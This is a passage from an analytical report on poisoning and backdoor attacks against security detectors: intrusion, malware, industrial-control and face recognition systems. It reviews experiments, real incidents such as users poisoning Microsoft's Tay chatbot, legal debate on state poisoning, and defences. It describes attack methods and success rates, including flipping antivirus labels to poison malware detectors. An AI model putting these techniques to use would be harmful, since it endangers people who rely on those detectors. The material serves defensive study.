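The experiments used about nine million connections from a university network, some of them from a botnet, a group of infected computers under one attacker's control. Against a detector built from decision trees, the attack's success rate was up to 70% at a poison rate of 0.1% and reached 95% at 1%. A neural network was generally harder to fool. Larger triggers tended to work better, but they also leave more for a defender to find.

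In a training set of ten million half-minute windows, 0.1% is 10,000 windows. A computer produces 2,880 of these a day, so an attacker who controlled one machine inside the network could supply all 10,000 in about three and a half days.

Ensuring that the poisoned windows keep the label "harmless" is harder. The trigger consists of connections copied from botnet traffic, so if a fixed rule recognises them, the operator will label the windows as attacks and the model will learn nothing that helps the attacker. An analyst might also become suspicious of an office computer that repeats the same few connections all day. To make the trigger less conspicuous, Severi and colleagues generated a version whose other details imitate ordinary traffic. This version still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the decision trees once the poison rate reached 0.5%.

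### Harmless programs with a hidden mark

The 2020 study of malware classifiers also used clean-label poisoning. Severi, Meyer and colleagues altered a few properties of harmless programs and added the programs to the training data, so that malware with the same combination of properties could evade detection.

On EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training files, 6,000 marked programs reduced a decision-tree model's detection of marked malware from 100% to less than 3%. With 1,500 marked programs, or 0.25% of the set, the model missed more than half of the marked malware.

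These figures assume an attacker who can set any property to any value found in harmless files. In practice, many properties are hard to control, and changing a program's properties can stop it from running. The researchers' tool could reliably edit only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 properties. An attacker limited to those 17, with no inside access to the model, used 6,000 marked programs to lower detection of marked malware to between 45% and 57%.

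Marking the malware also broke some of it. When the researchers ran the marked samples in an isolated test environment, 61% to 66% were still malicious. This is a minor problem for an attacker, who can test each program and discard the broken ones. The number of uploads is a more serious obstacle. To poison 1% of a training set of 100 million files, an attacker would need the vendor to collect a million marked programs.

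The attack was hard to hide without weakening it. A filter that flagged unusual combinations of the 32 most important properties removed all 6,000 marked programs in the stronger versions of the attack, along with 11,000 to 15,000 ordinary ones. It found only about 200 marked programs in a version designed to blend in. But when that version used the 17 editable properties, the models still detected 83% to 85% of marked malware.

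### Turning antivirus labels against the detector

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can influence the labels used to train malware detectors. Antivirus engines often recognise malware by a short sequence of bytes, while a learned detector typically relies on broader features of the file. Changing the sequence can therefore flip the antivirus verdict while barely changing the features the learned detector uses. A company that trains its detector with this verdict as the label teaches it that a file very similar to known malware is harmless.

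An attacker can also do the reverse by inserting a suspicious sequence into a harmless program. Antivirus engines then label the altered program as malware, and a model trained on that label may start flagging the original.

A single wrong label has little effect, so the attacker uploads many slightly different copies of the mislabelled file. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model classifies a file by the labels of similar files in its training set, and that ten of these are correctly labelled "malware". If the attacker adds five copies labelled "harmless", 67% of the similar files still have the correct label, but if the attacker adds 100, only 9% do.

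Yang and colleagues tested 13 antivirus engines separately. By changing only a few bytes, they turned a malware verdict into a harmless one in 91% of attempts on average. They turned a harmless verdict into a malware one in 86% of attempts on ten of the engines, but found no sequence that worked on the other three. They then trained eight machine-learning detectors on sets that included altered copies of 60 target files, half of them malware and half harmless. The last two columns show how often the detectors misclassified the original targets when the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone and when they came from all 13 engines.

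| Copies per target | Poison rate per target | Poison rate for all 60 | Defender labels | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The paper's summary pairs the 92% success rate with a poison rate of 0.06% per target, but the detectors in that test were trained on copies of all 60 targets, which made up 3.7% of the data. Tests with one target at a time are more convincing. A hundred copies of the WannaCry ransomware made all eight detectors classify the original as benign, and five copies fooled four of them. When the target was the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software, five copies made six of the eight flag it as malware. These figures are for labels from all 13 engines. The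 detectors' performance on other files barely changed.

This attack avoids two difficulties of the 2020 attack. The altered copies don't have to run, because they only need to end up in a training set, and the attacker eventually releases the unaltered original. Uploading five or a hundred files is also much easier than uploading a million. Whether so few would be enough among 100 million files is unknown, because the researchers' whole collection had only 241,070. In the simplified picture, only the number of similar files matters, so a large training set would protect the detector only if it contained more correctly labelled relatives of the target.

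On the real VirusTotal, the researchers had more success making harmless programs look malicious than making malware look harmless. Dataset builders commonly count a file as malware if about ten engines flag it. For 30 altered harmless programs, the average number of engines that flagged each one rose from 0 to 25.9. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a "harmless" label. The researchers have therefore made malware pass as harmless only with the smaller set of engines, where they could test each engine as often as they liked.

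Ordinary antivirus software would limit the damage from a poisoned model. The antivirus engines recognised all the malware targets in their original form, so a computer that runs such an engine alongside the learned detector would still block them. A second tool helps the maker of a wrongly flagged program less if either tool can block it. An analyst can add the program to a list of exceptions, but customers may have lost access to it by then.

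Six existing defences reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to only between 82% and 87%. Most of them search for training examples that look out of place, but the altered copies look like normal programs. Yang and colleagues suggest finding groups of near-identical files and limiting their number or weight in training. This targets the repetition the attack depends on, but they have not tested it. They also recommend running doubtful files in an isolated environment before accepting their labels.

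### Slow changes to what counts as normal

Some network detectors, like video anomaly detectors, learn only from normal activity. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied how an attacker could gradually widen the range of what such a detector accepts. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to monitor traffic volumes on the links of a large network. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of the normal variation. The detector ignores changes along those directions and measures what is left over. For a surge of size a at an angle θ to the normal directions, this is

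leftover = a² × sin²θ

At an angle of 60 degrees, 75% of the surge's squared size is left over, but at 20 degrees only 12% is. An attacker can reduce the angle by sending irregular extra traffic along the planned route while the detector is collecting training data. The detector then learns that traffic on this route often varies.

In the team's experiments, the clean detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links during training raised the miss rate to 24%. In a slower version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week and had a 50% chance of going undetected after three weeks. This is among the more realistic poisoning attacks because it needs no access to the detector or its labels. An analyst who saw traffic grow by 16% in three weeks might well attribute it to new customers. Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a defence for this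 type of detector.

Industrial plants use similar detectors for sensor readings, but there the attacker usually has to falsify readings without setting off the detector before it has learned to accept them. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested neural networks that predict sensor values and are regularly retrained on recent data. If r₁ to r_W are the last W prediction errors and τ is the threshold, the detector raises an alarm only if

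min(r₁, …, r_W) > τ

The detector raises no alarm if even one error in the sequence is small, so short spikes don't cause false alarms. The researchers made the detector accept specific later attacks without much effect on normal operation. However, an attacker who doesn't know when the detector is retrained has to inject the false readings repeatedly, and each attempt could set off an alarm.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports much stronger resistance in tests on data from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for research. In most of the ten attacks studied, the false reading was far above anything in the training data, and no gradual poisoning could get the detector to accept it. The researchers had to scale the attacks down before they could test poisoning at all, and they concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated". A simple fixed upper limit for each sensor would also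 catch the very high readings in the original attacks, whatever the model had learned.

The attacker may not have to work gradually if the plant trains its detector on stored records. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack records to the normal training data from SWaT, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of that data. They also tested adding random noise to normal records. The study compared 11 detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found and the share of alarms that are real into a number from 0 to 1. The table shows seven of the detectors.

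| Detector | F1 score, clean | Largest loss of F1 | Attacks missed, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 0.442 | 20% |
| Local density (LOF) | 0.876 | 0.660 | 14% |
| Angles between records (ABOD) | 0.874 | 0.674 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.848 | 0.648 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 | 29% |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 42% |

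The four detectors with the best clean scores in the table lost at least half of their score, and 1% of randomly chosen attack records was enough to cause most of the loss. The reason is clear for the nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance from a new record to the fifth-closest one in the training set. If the training set already contains five records of a similar attack, that distance is small and the new attack looks normal. The noise had little effect on any detector.

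The test probably exaggerates the danger for most of the detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so records from the same attack could appear in both the training and test data. A real attacker would have to carry out an attack while the plant was collecting data, get it recorded as normal and later repeat it closely. The isolation forest's perfect stability is less impressive because it missed 42% of attacks even before any poisoning.

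PCA did well here, although Rubinstein and colleagues had successfully poisoned a PCA detector. The two results are compatible because randomly chosen attack records pull the model in many directions at once, while the traffic in the 2009 experiments pulled it towards one planned attack. Low losses in the SWaT test therefore suggest that a detector can cope with careless record-keeping, but not necessarily with contamination designed to mislead it.

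Detectors that learn continually can also be poisoned through a replay buffer, a store of old data that is mixed into each new round of training. When Ariffin and colleagues trained a neural network on new kinds of attack in four stages without any old data, it forgot almost everything it had learned before and its accuracy fell to 0.5%. With a buffer of 1% to 10% of the earlier flows, accuracy was at least 99.5%. In face extractors, training on clean photos can gradually erase a backdoor, but a poisoned buffer would keep reinforcing it.

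The researchers then corrupted the buffer in two ways. Giving every stored flow a wrong label reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. The paper's 1% budget for this attack is the size of the buffer, not the share of labels changed. The other attack altered the timing of some stored flows and labelled them harmless. Accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, and in six of nine measurements, 95% to 100% of attacks with the trigger went undetected. The other three measurements gave impossible values of 150% to 220% because the count included errors that the newly added triggers had not caused.

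The average F1 score across the eight types of traffic fell from 0.996 to between 0.968 and 0.893, which might alert an operator who tracked it. But one type had only two test flows, and missing one of them would alone lower the average by about 0.04, so the operator could easily attribute a small drop to chance.

Both attacks require permission to change the stored data, which someone who only sends traffic does not have. An intruder with that access might also be able to switch off the alarms, although a silent detector would probably be noticed sooner than a backdoored one.

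## What has happened outside laboratories

Researchers have poisoned face matchers, object detectors and malware classifiers many times in experiments. Far fewer real attacks on security systems have been publicly recorded, and most of those did not involve tampering with training data. *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 version has 68 case studies, of which MITRE classes 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises by researchers. Only two of the incidents involve poisoned training data, and neither concerns a camera or a scanner.

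The table sorts the most relevant incidents by what the attacker corrupted. It also includes two demonstrations by the security company ESET.

| Case | Date | What was corrupted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware copies on VirusTotal | 2020 | Training data | Vendors labelled broken files as ransomware |
| Tay chatbot | March 2016 | Training data | Chatbot posted abuse |
| Shanghai tax fraud | From 2018 | Live input | False invoices worth 500 million yuan |
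| California benefit fraud | 2020 to 2021 | Reference photos | At least $3.4 million paid out |
| Clearview AI exposure | April 2020 | Nothing, as far as is known | Outsider reached private code and videos |
| ESET, bank account | Reported 2026 | Live input | Account opened for an invented person |
| ESET, railway station | Reported 2026 | Live input | Watchlist system missed a listed man |

### Altered malware on VirusTotal

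In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% alike, and they all had the same build time. The researchers found that someone had run one original file through a public tool that rewrites a program's code. Most of the resulting files didn't run, but several antivirus vendors began to label them as the ransomware anyway.

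According to MITRE, these files poisoned the data that models use to recognise the ransomware. The evidence for the uploads and labels is better than the evidence for any damage. MITRE does not name a model that later made a mistake, identify the uploader, or cite a published report. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

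The uploader's aim is also unclear. The copies were labelled "ransomware", so a model trained on them would probably become more likely to flag the original, if it changed at all. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, needed many copies labelled as harmless to get malware past a detector. The uploader may have hoped that detectors would start flagging harmless programs with similar code, or may only have been testing how vendors react.

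Batchelder and Jia (2013) had warned the antivirus industry about false alarms of this kind seven years earlier. They listed specially made samples as a way to cause false alarms, widely or for a chosen target, and to damage a vendor's finances and brand. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues later developed a method that adds small malicious patterns to harmless programs, so that antivirus engines mislabel them and models trained on those labels learn the mistake. Like Yang and colleagues' work, this was an experiment, and it doesn't show that criminals have carried out such an attack.

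The other poisoning incident concerns Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users coordinated to send it abuse, and it began sending similar abuse to other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The evidence is strong because the incident happened in public and Microsoft apologised for it.

### False video and false documents

The best-documented attack on a face recognition system did not alter the model or its training data. From 2018, two people in Shanghai impersonated other people to pass a government tax platform's identity check, and used a shell company to issue false invoices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the pair bought personal details and sharp photos on an online black market and used an app to turn the photos into videos of faces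 that nodded and blinked. They then used a specially prepared phone to send the videos to the platform in place of live camera footage.

Prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post. MITRE says the pair collected $77 million, but this seems to be a misunderstanding, and their own earnings may have been far smaller. The evidence for the fraud itself is strong. Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that two people received jail sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan in what appears to be the same case.

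AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) classifies the case under adversarial examples, a term that usually means inputs computed to exploit a weakness in a model. The fraudsters instead injected a convincing video, which an accurate, unpoisoned face matcher would accept because it showed the right face. Authenticating the camera is harder for a service like this than for an airport because the camera belongs to the user.

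In California, a man used wigs to defeat an identity check. Between October 2020 and December 2021, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photos of himself in a wig, then took selfies in the same wig. The identity company ID.me compared each selfie with the licence photo. The software correctly matched the two pictures of the same man, but the reference photo was false, as it is when two people share a blended passport photo. In May 2023, a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

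Criminals can now buy software that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. In October 2024, researchers at Cato Networks reported that a group was selling one such program, called ProKYC. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the same combination of false documents, swapped faces and tools that inject video into a camera feed.

### Exposed systems and simulated attacks

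Some reported cases show only that an attacker could have corrupted a system. In April 2020, a researcher found that Clearview AI, a company that searches web photos for faces, had a badly configured server that let anyone register for access to its private code. The code contained passwords and keys, including keys to storage with 70,000 video samples. MITRE warns that an attacker with this access could have corrupted later versions of the product, but reports no sign that anyone did.

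Trend Micro, another security company, described one of its own cases as "a real-world data poisoning attack", but the researchers, Oliveira and Fiser, carried out the attack themselves. MITRE lists the case as an exercise, and *Silent Sabotage*, the research behind it, calls the attack simulated. Oliveira and Fiser found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are online stores of packaged software, and these held 1,453 AI models. About 70% of the registries gave outsiders too much access, in some cases permission to upload altered packages. The exposure was real and serious, but replacing a stored model would be model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

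Security researchers also found the flaws in ZKTeco door terminals, Windows Hello and the Rapiscan baggage scanner. Trend Micro found that anyone could use USB to copy the photos stored on a face terminal.

### ESET's demonstrations

Jake Moore, an adviser at ESET, carried out three tests of face recognition, none of which involved poisoning. The company's news site, WeLiveSecurity, described them before a conference in March 2026.

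In the first, Moore walked through a public place with modified smart glasses that photographed strangers and found their names and social media profiles within seconds. The face search was uncorrupted and worked as intended, and the people at risk were those it identified.

Moore then used AI-generated images and free software to open a real bank account for a person who didn't exist. The bank's face recognition accepted the invented face as genuine at enrolment, and the face stayed in its records as a false reference until he closed the account. The bank has since blocked the method.

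In the third test, Moore added himself to a face recognition watchlist at a busy London railway station and walked past the cameras. Software replaced his face in the camera feed with Tom Cruise's, and the system, which British police also use, never flagged him. The attack falsified the live input, so replacing the model would not have helped.

The tests are more convincing than a laboratory study in one respect, because Moore used real services. But WeLiveSecurity doesn't report how many attempts he made or explain how the altered picture got into the station's feed, which would be the hard part for a real fugitive. Someone who can change what a station's cameras transmit has already broken into its video network, and could perhaps remove himself from the footage entirely.

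### Has anyone poisoned a deployed system?

MITRE's catalogue contains no confirmed poisoning of a face recognition, weapon detection or baggage screening system in use. Such attacks may still have happened. Companies such as Trend Micro submit cases to the catalogue, so a poisoned camera system would appear there only if somebody noticed the problem, worked out the cause and was willing to publish the finding.

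One explanation is that such attacks are rare because criminals have easier options. Planting a backdoor in a face matcher takes access, planning and often an insider. The Shanghai fraudsters needed some photos and a phone, and the man in California needed wigs. Even attackers who target a model directly may use simple methods. MITRE describes phishing websites from 2022 whose makers had altered company logos by hand. The logos fooled the model that looked for copied brands, but other parts of the same product still caught the websites.

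The other explanation is that a working backdoor leaves no visible trace. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, calls data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability" and notes that users may never see the original manipulation. Accuracy tests and entry logs would show nothing unusual. An investigator who found a wrong match would probably attribute it to ordinary error, since clean systems make mistakes too.

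How much the empty record proves depends on how often a poisoning would become public. Suppose n systems have been poisoned and each case independently has a chance d of being discovered and reported. Then

chance of no public case = (1 − d)^n

If half of all poisonings came to light, five poisonings would leave no public case only 3% of the time, so the absence of public cases would be good evidence that there had been very few. If only one in a hundred came to light, a hundred poisonings would leave no public case 37% of the time. Nobody knows what share of poisonings comes to light, and it surely varies by attacker.

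The lack of public cases suggests that ordinary criminals rarely use backdoors. Victims of theft and fraud complain, and in both Shanghai and California the authorities eventually found out how the fraudsters had passed the face check. A gang that regularly used backdoors would also risk being found out. An intelligence agency that used them to get its officers past border cameras unnoticed would steal nothing and have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence about whether agencies do this.

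Searches of datasets and models haven't shown whether this poisoning has happened outside laboratories either, because Carlini and colleagues did not search the face datasets and the scans of Hugging Face could not detect a learned backdoor.

### Corrupting an opponent's data

Military and legal writers discuss data poisoning as something states might do to one another. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target*, published in the US publication Lawfare, that corrupting data is becoming a possible military strategy as armed forces rely more on AI to analyse it. The US military uses an AI system called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools. Bresnick and Probasco add that the consequences for civilian uses of data could be profound.

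Writers for Articles of War, a blog of the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, disagree about whether poisoning would be useful and how the law should treat it. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should poison its enemies' data. An enemy drone trained on corrupted images might fail to recognise American vehicles. Even an enemy who only suspected poisoning might stop trusting its systems and go back to slower human decisions. Conti considers using a compromised enemy engineer the most effective method, but also the hardest and riskiest. He argues that US law would let the president authorise such an operation as covert action, with notice to Congress.

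Conti also raises several objections to his own proposal. China and Russia are developing defences, and they could retaliate against American models, which often depend on open, commercial or foreign data. An enemy might keep using a damaged but still lethal system and blame the United States if it killed civilians. He also admits that poisoning makes a misidentification more likely but cannot guarantee one.

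In *Attacking Big Data*, published by Articles of War, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether international law would allow the United States to corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. They think this would be unlikely to count as a use of force, but could be an unlawful intervention if it aimed to coerce China in matters that are its own to decide. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might break neither rule, but say they are not advocating one.

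In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore largely agrees that the law leaves room for such operations, but sees this as a gap to close. The law of armed conflict applies once fighting begins, while poisoning mostly takes place years earlier. Sabotaged fuel affects the vehicles that burn it, but poisoned data can spread much further because civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets, and it may be impossible to remove from a trained model. White looks for a basis for restraint in the Martens Clause, a principle of humanitarian law for cases that existing rules don't cover. He concedes that the clause would not provide detailed rules and, on the orthodox view, doesn't apply before a conflict either.

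Conti and White differ most on whether an attacker can control the effects. Conti wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and backdoor experiments give him some support, since the models usually behave normally without the trigger. But the experiments also support White's worry about control. Ma and colleagues' T-shirt backdoor partly survived retraining by a new owner, and the umbrella backdoor would hide any civilian carrying an umbrella. A state that poisoned a public dataset could not choose who trained on it, and those users could include its own suppliers.

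None of the three Articles of War pieces identifies a case in which a state has poisoned another's training data. Corn and Jensen's historical examples involve other kinds of sabotage, such as the altered software that the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. White writes that data poisoning "will continue to occur", but gives no example. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* presents the practice as fact in its headline, but the article appears to paraphrase Conti's proposal and is not evidence that the US military has done this.

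### Who bears the harm

A false match can harm someone who has never been near the system. The tax fraudsters in Shanghai acted under other people's names, and the false claims in California used real people's identities. Bank customers face a similar risk. Caixin Global's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing woman who lost 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) within minutes in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer had persuaded her to move her savings to a new account. Face recognition was supposed to verify the transfer that emptied that account.

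A backdoor could make such a case harder to correct. If an attacker made the system treat an employee and an intruder as the same person, the log would record the intruder's entry as the employee's, and the employee would have to dispute the record of a system with excellent test results. With a watchlist, the police would stop the person who happened to resemble the identity the attacker had chosen.

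A missed threat harms people who had no say in buying the detector, such as plane passengers or school pupils. Military errors can be worse. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that corrupt data in systems that advise commanders can lead to attacks on the wrong targets, more civilian deaths and unintended escalation, even when a human formally makes the decision. That person may have little other information to base the decision on.

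Operators also lose money and trust, as California did when it paid benefits to people whom ID.me had wrongly verified. An operator investigating a backdoored model's failure would probably start by repeating the acceptance test. The model would pass again, and the operator would suspect the guard, the camera or the person who complained.

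## Detecting, removing and preventing corruption

A vendor that trains its own face matcher can search the training photos for signs of tampering. A buyer usually gets only the finished model, and the staff at a gate or scanner can only watch the system at work. These groups need different defences, most of which researchers have tested only on simpler models or against triggers more conspicuous than a careful attacker would choose.

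### With the training data

Two early filters look for altered photos among those that share a label. If an attacker labels 50 strangers in red glasses as "Boris", the model recognises the real Boris by his face and the strangers by their glasses, so different neurons should respond to the two groups. Activation clustering uses these responses to split the photos under each name into groups, one of which may be the altered photos. The other filter, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the responses for one label vary most and removes the photos furthest along it.

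The 2020 study that tested seven everyday objects as triggers also tested both filters and two other defences, Neural Cleanse, which inspects a finished model, and STRIP, which inspects each new photo once the model is in use. The defence tests left out the earrings, which had worked poorly as a trigger.

| Trigger | Activation clustering: altered photos found | Spectral signatures: altered photos found | Neural Cleanse: backdoored models found | STRIP: photos with trigger found |
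|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 43% | 44% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 47% | 41% | 10% | 41% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 54% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 48% | 44% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 42% | 45% | 0% | 39% |

Activation clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photos, so discarding photos at random would have worked about as well. The researchers found that real objects and ordinary faces activate many of the same neurons, probably because ordinary photos already contain similar objects. The dots and squares used in earlier tests of these defences were easier to tell apart from a face.

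Finding only some of the altered photos is not enough to stop the attack. When the researchers removed the ones that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. The training set had about 140 altered photos, so a filter that finds 43% of them leaves about 80.

Limiting the number of photos per person does not require detecting poisoned ones. Le Roux and colleagues recommend such a limit for face extractors, along with a dataset that includes many people. In their dataset of 5.8 million photos, a cap of 500 per person would keep the photos under the attacker's chosen name to at most 0.009% of the total, just under the 0.01% at which the attack failed. The attacker could respond by spreading the altered photos over several names, which worked in the experiment with shuffled labels, but only at a poison rate of 5%.

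### Removing the identities a model learns fastest

Le Roux and colleagues also designed a defence called Early Identity Pruning. During training, the program counts how often the model names each person correctly. After every 500 batches, it removes the person with the highest score from the training set and starts counting again, until ten people are gone. (The printed algorithm picks the lowest score, but this must be a slip, since its own comment says the opposite.)

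The method works because a model usually learns a trigger before it learns real faces, so the false identity tends to get a high score first. With 1,024 photos per batch, the program removes the tenth person after the model has trained on 5.1 million photos, which is less than one full pass through the dataset. Normal training in these experiments takes 120 passes.

The attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000 on all five extractor designs. The finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones, even though the program had also removed nine innocent people, a small loss among thousands.

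These results do not cover an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could divide the altered photos among more than ten names, so that some survive the pruning, or use a fainter trigger that the model learns more slowly. Shuffled labels might defeat the method altogether, because no single name would stand out.

The difference in speed also appeared in models trained from scratch. If a vendor fine-tunes a trained extractor on people it already knows, the model recognises most of them from the start, so a quickly learned identity would be much harder to spot.

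### Asking vision-language models to look at the photos

A person checking a training set might notice odd makeup or an edited-in sticker, but nobody can check millions of photos. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) gave this task to five vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. They asked each model to look for stickers, unnatural cosmetics, digitally inserted accessories and strange noise, and treated an image as poisoned if at least three models reported any of these.

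The test used 100 images from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of animals and vehicles. The models' vote caught all 37 altered images, but it also wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean photos in one face dataset and 1 of 83 in the other. One of the models, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes on either face dataset, so it was more accurate on faces than the vote.

Only 27 of the altered images showed faces, which is too few to establish that the method never misses one. A method that misses one altered face in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. False alarms could be a burden, since a dataset of 5.8 million photos would produce between 70,000 and 320,000 of them at the rates in this test. The vendor would also have to send every photo to several outside companies, which the people in the photos may not have agreed to.

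The models' instructions described the kinds of trigger the researchers had used. Photos of a volunteer wearing real glasses contain no trace of editing, and a pair of glasses would not be an obvious reason for the models to flag a photo.

Wahida and colleagues also repair the flagged images instead of discarding them. Their program changes the pixels until a clean classifier gives the right name, and it succeeded every time. But the program needs a classifier trained only on clean data, and a vendor that had one could use it instead. The program also needs to know the right name, which is what a system at a door is supposed to find out. The repairs are also large. In the two face datasets, the largest change to any pixel averaged 22% and 33% of the full brightness range.

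### Tracing a trigger through an intrusion detector

An intrusion detector works with named measurements instead of pixels, which makes its decisions easier to take apart. Høyheim and colleagues use a property of many simple networks: for any single record, the score before the final step is a weighted sum of the measurements. The contribution of measurement j to the decision about record i is

φ_ij = β_ij × x_ij

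where x_ij is the measurement and β_ij is its weight for that record. The weights differ between records because different neurons are active. Their program calculates the contributions for all records that the detector calls harmless, groups similar records, and looks for measurements that contribute very differently in one group.

In the first test, one group stood out for its maximum time-to-live value, which was 66 in all 3,233 records. An analyst would find this suspicious because that value is a weak indicator of whether traffic is harmful. The program then deleted the model's connections through which this measurement affected the decision in the suspicious group. This requires no retraining.

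Before the repair, the detector recognised 5% of attacks that carried the trigger. Afterwards it recognised 91%, about the same as for attacks without the trigger. With a trigger made of two measurements, the share recognised rose from 0% to 90%.

The method needs records that contain the trigger, so a buyer who has only the model cannot use it. It also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless quirk of the data, so an analyst has to judge the result. The researchers used one simulated dataset and planted the backdoors themselves. Ordinary records in that dataset had maximum values between 62 and 64, so a simple check for unusual values would also have found the trigger value of 66. A trigger made of common values in a rare combination would be a harder test.

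### With only the finished model

A buyer without the training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls Neural Cleanse the first detector of backdoors in finished models. For each name the model can output, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to the images that makes the model give that name to everyone. Making a clean model identify every face as "Boris" takes a large change, but a small one may be enough if a backdoor trigger already produces that name.

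The program then compares the sizes of these changes across all the names:

score = |size − median size| / (1.48 × typical distance from the median)

A score above 2 for an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. If most names need a change of about 1,000 pixels, with a typical deviation of 100, and "Boris" needs only 300, his score is 700 / (1.48 × 100), or about 4.7.

Neural Cleanse found none of the models with a bandana trigger. A bandana covers much of the face, so the change that imitates it is not especially small. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the method also missed every model with a tattoo trigger, and the tattoos were small. It did best on the coloured dots, which look most like the artificial patterns researchers had tested it on.

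Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, adapted the search to objects that people wear. They first look for a pattern v that minimises

average of [loss(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ × edges(v) + λ₂ × ‖v‖₁]

over 200 clean photos x. The first term is small when the model f gives the target name t, the second penalises patterns with many edges, and the third penalises large changes. The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The program then compares the smudge with a collection of pictures of hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches, places each object where it fits best, and tests which ones fool the model.

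The researchers trained 50 backdoored models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The collection contained similar accessories but not the triggers themselves. An object of the right type and colour was among the program's top five suggestions in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a search that tried every object in many positions. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the program identified the right ones only 20% of the time. Even so, the objects it suggested fooled those models 89% of the time on average, which would be enough to warn a buyer.

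The method is much worse at deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Raj and colleagues report that, on 10 backdoored and 10 clean models, it caught 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. At those rates, if one in a hundred models on the market had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored. Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, where an ordinary accessory really does confuse a clean model. A buyer might want to know about those too, but rejecting every flagged model would rule out about half of the market.

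Su and colleagues' method needs even less access to the model. They mix three clean images in different proportions and map the label the model gives each mixture. In a clean model, the three correct labels cover large areas of the map, but in a backdoored one these areas shrink and the attacker's label surrounds them. They report better results than earlier methods against seven attacks on general image classifiers.

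All three methods need a model that outputs labels, and modern face extractors output embeddings instead. A defender could search for a pattern that makes different people's embeddings similar, but some patterns, such as a faint wave over the whole face, have the same effect on clean extractors.

None of these searches would find a model that someone has edited to hide one person or to treat two people as the same person, because such an edit has no trigger. A buyer would have to check the rank of the last layer or compare that layer's output with an earlier layer's.

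Høyheim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that no test can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk of a backdoor but does not rule one out, so the model's source still matters.

### Scanning object detectors

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that counts the labels on an object detector's candidate boxes before the detector discards duplicates and weak candidates. If 60% of the objects in the training data were people, about 60% of a clean detector's candidate boxes should be labelled as people. Training with a backdoor distorts these proportions, even on images without the trigger.

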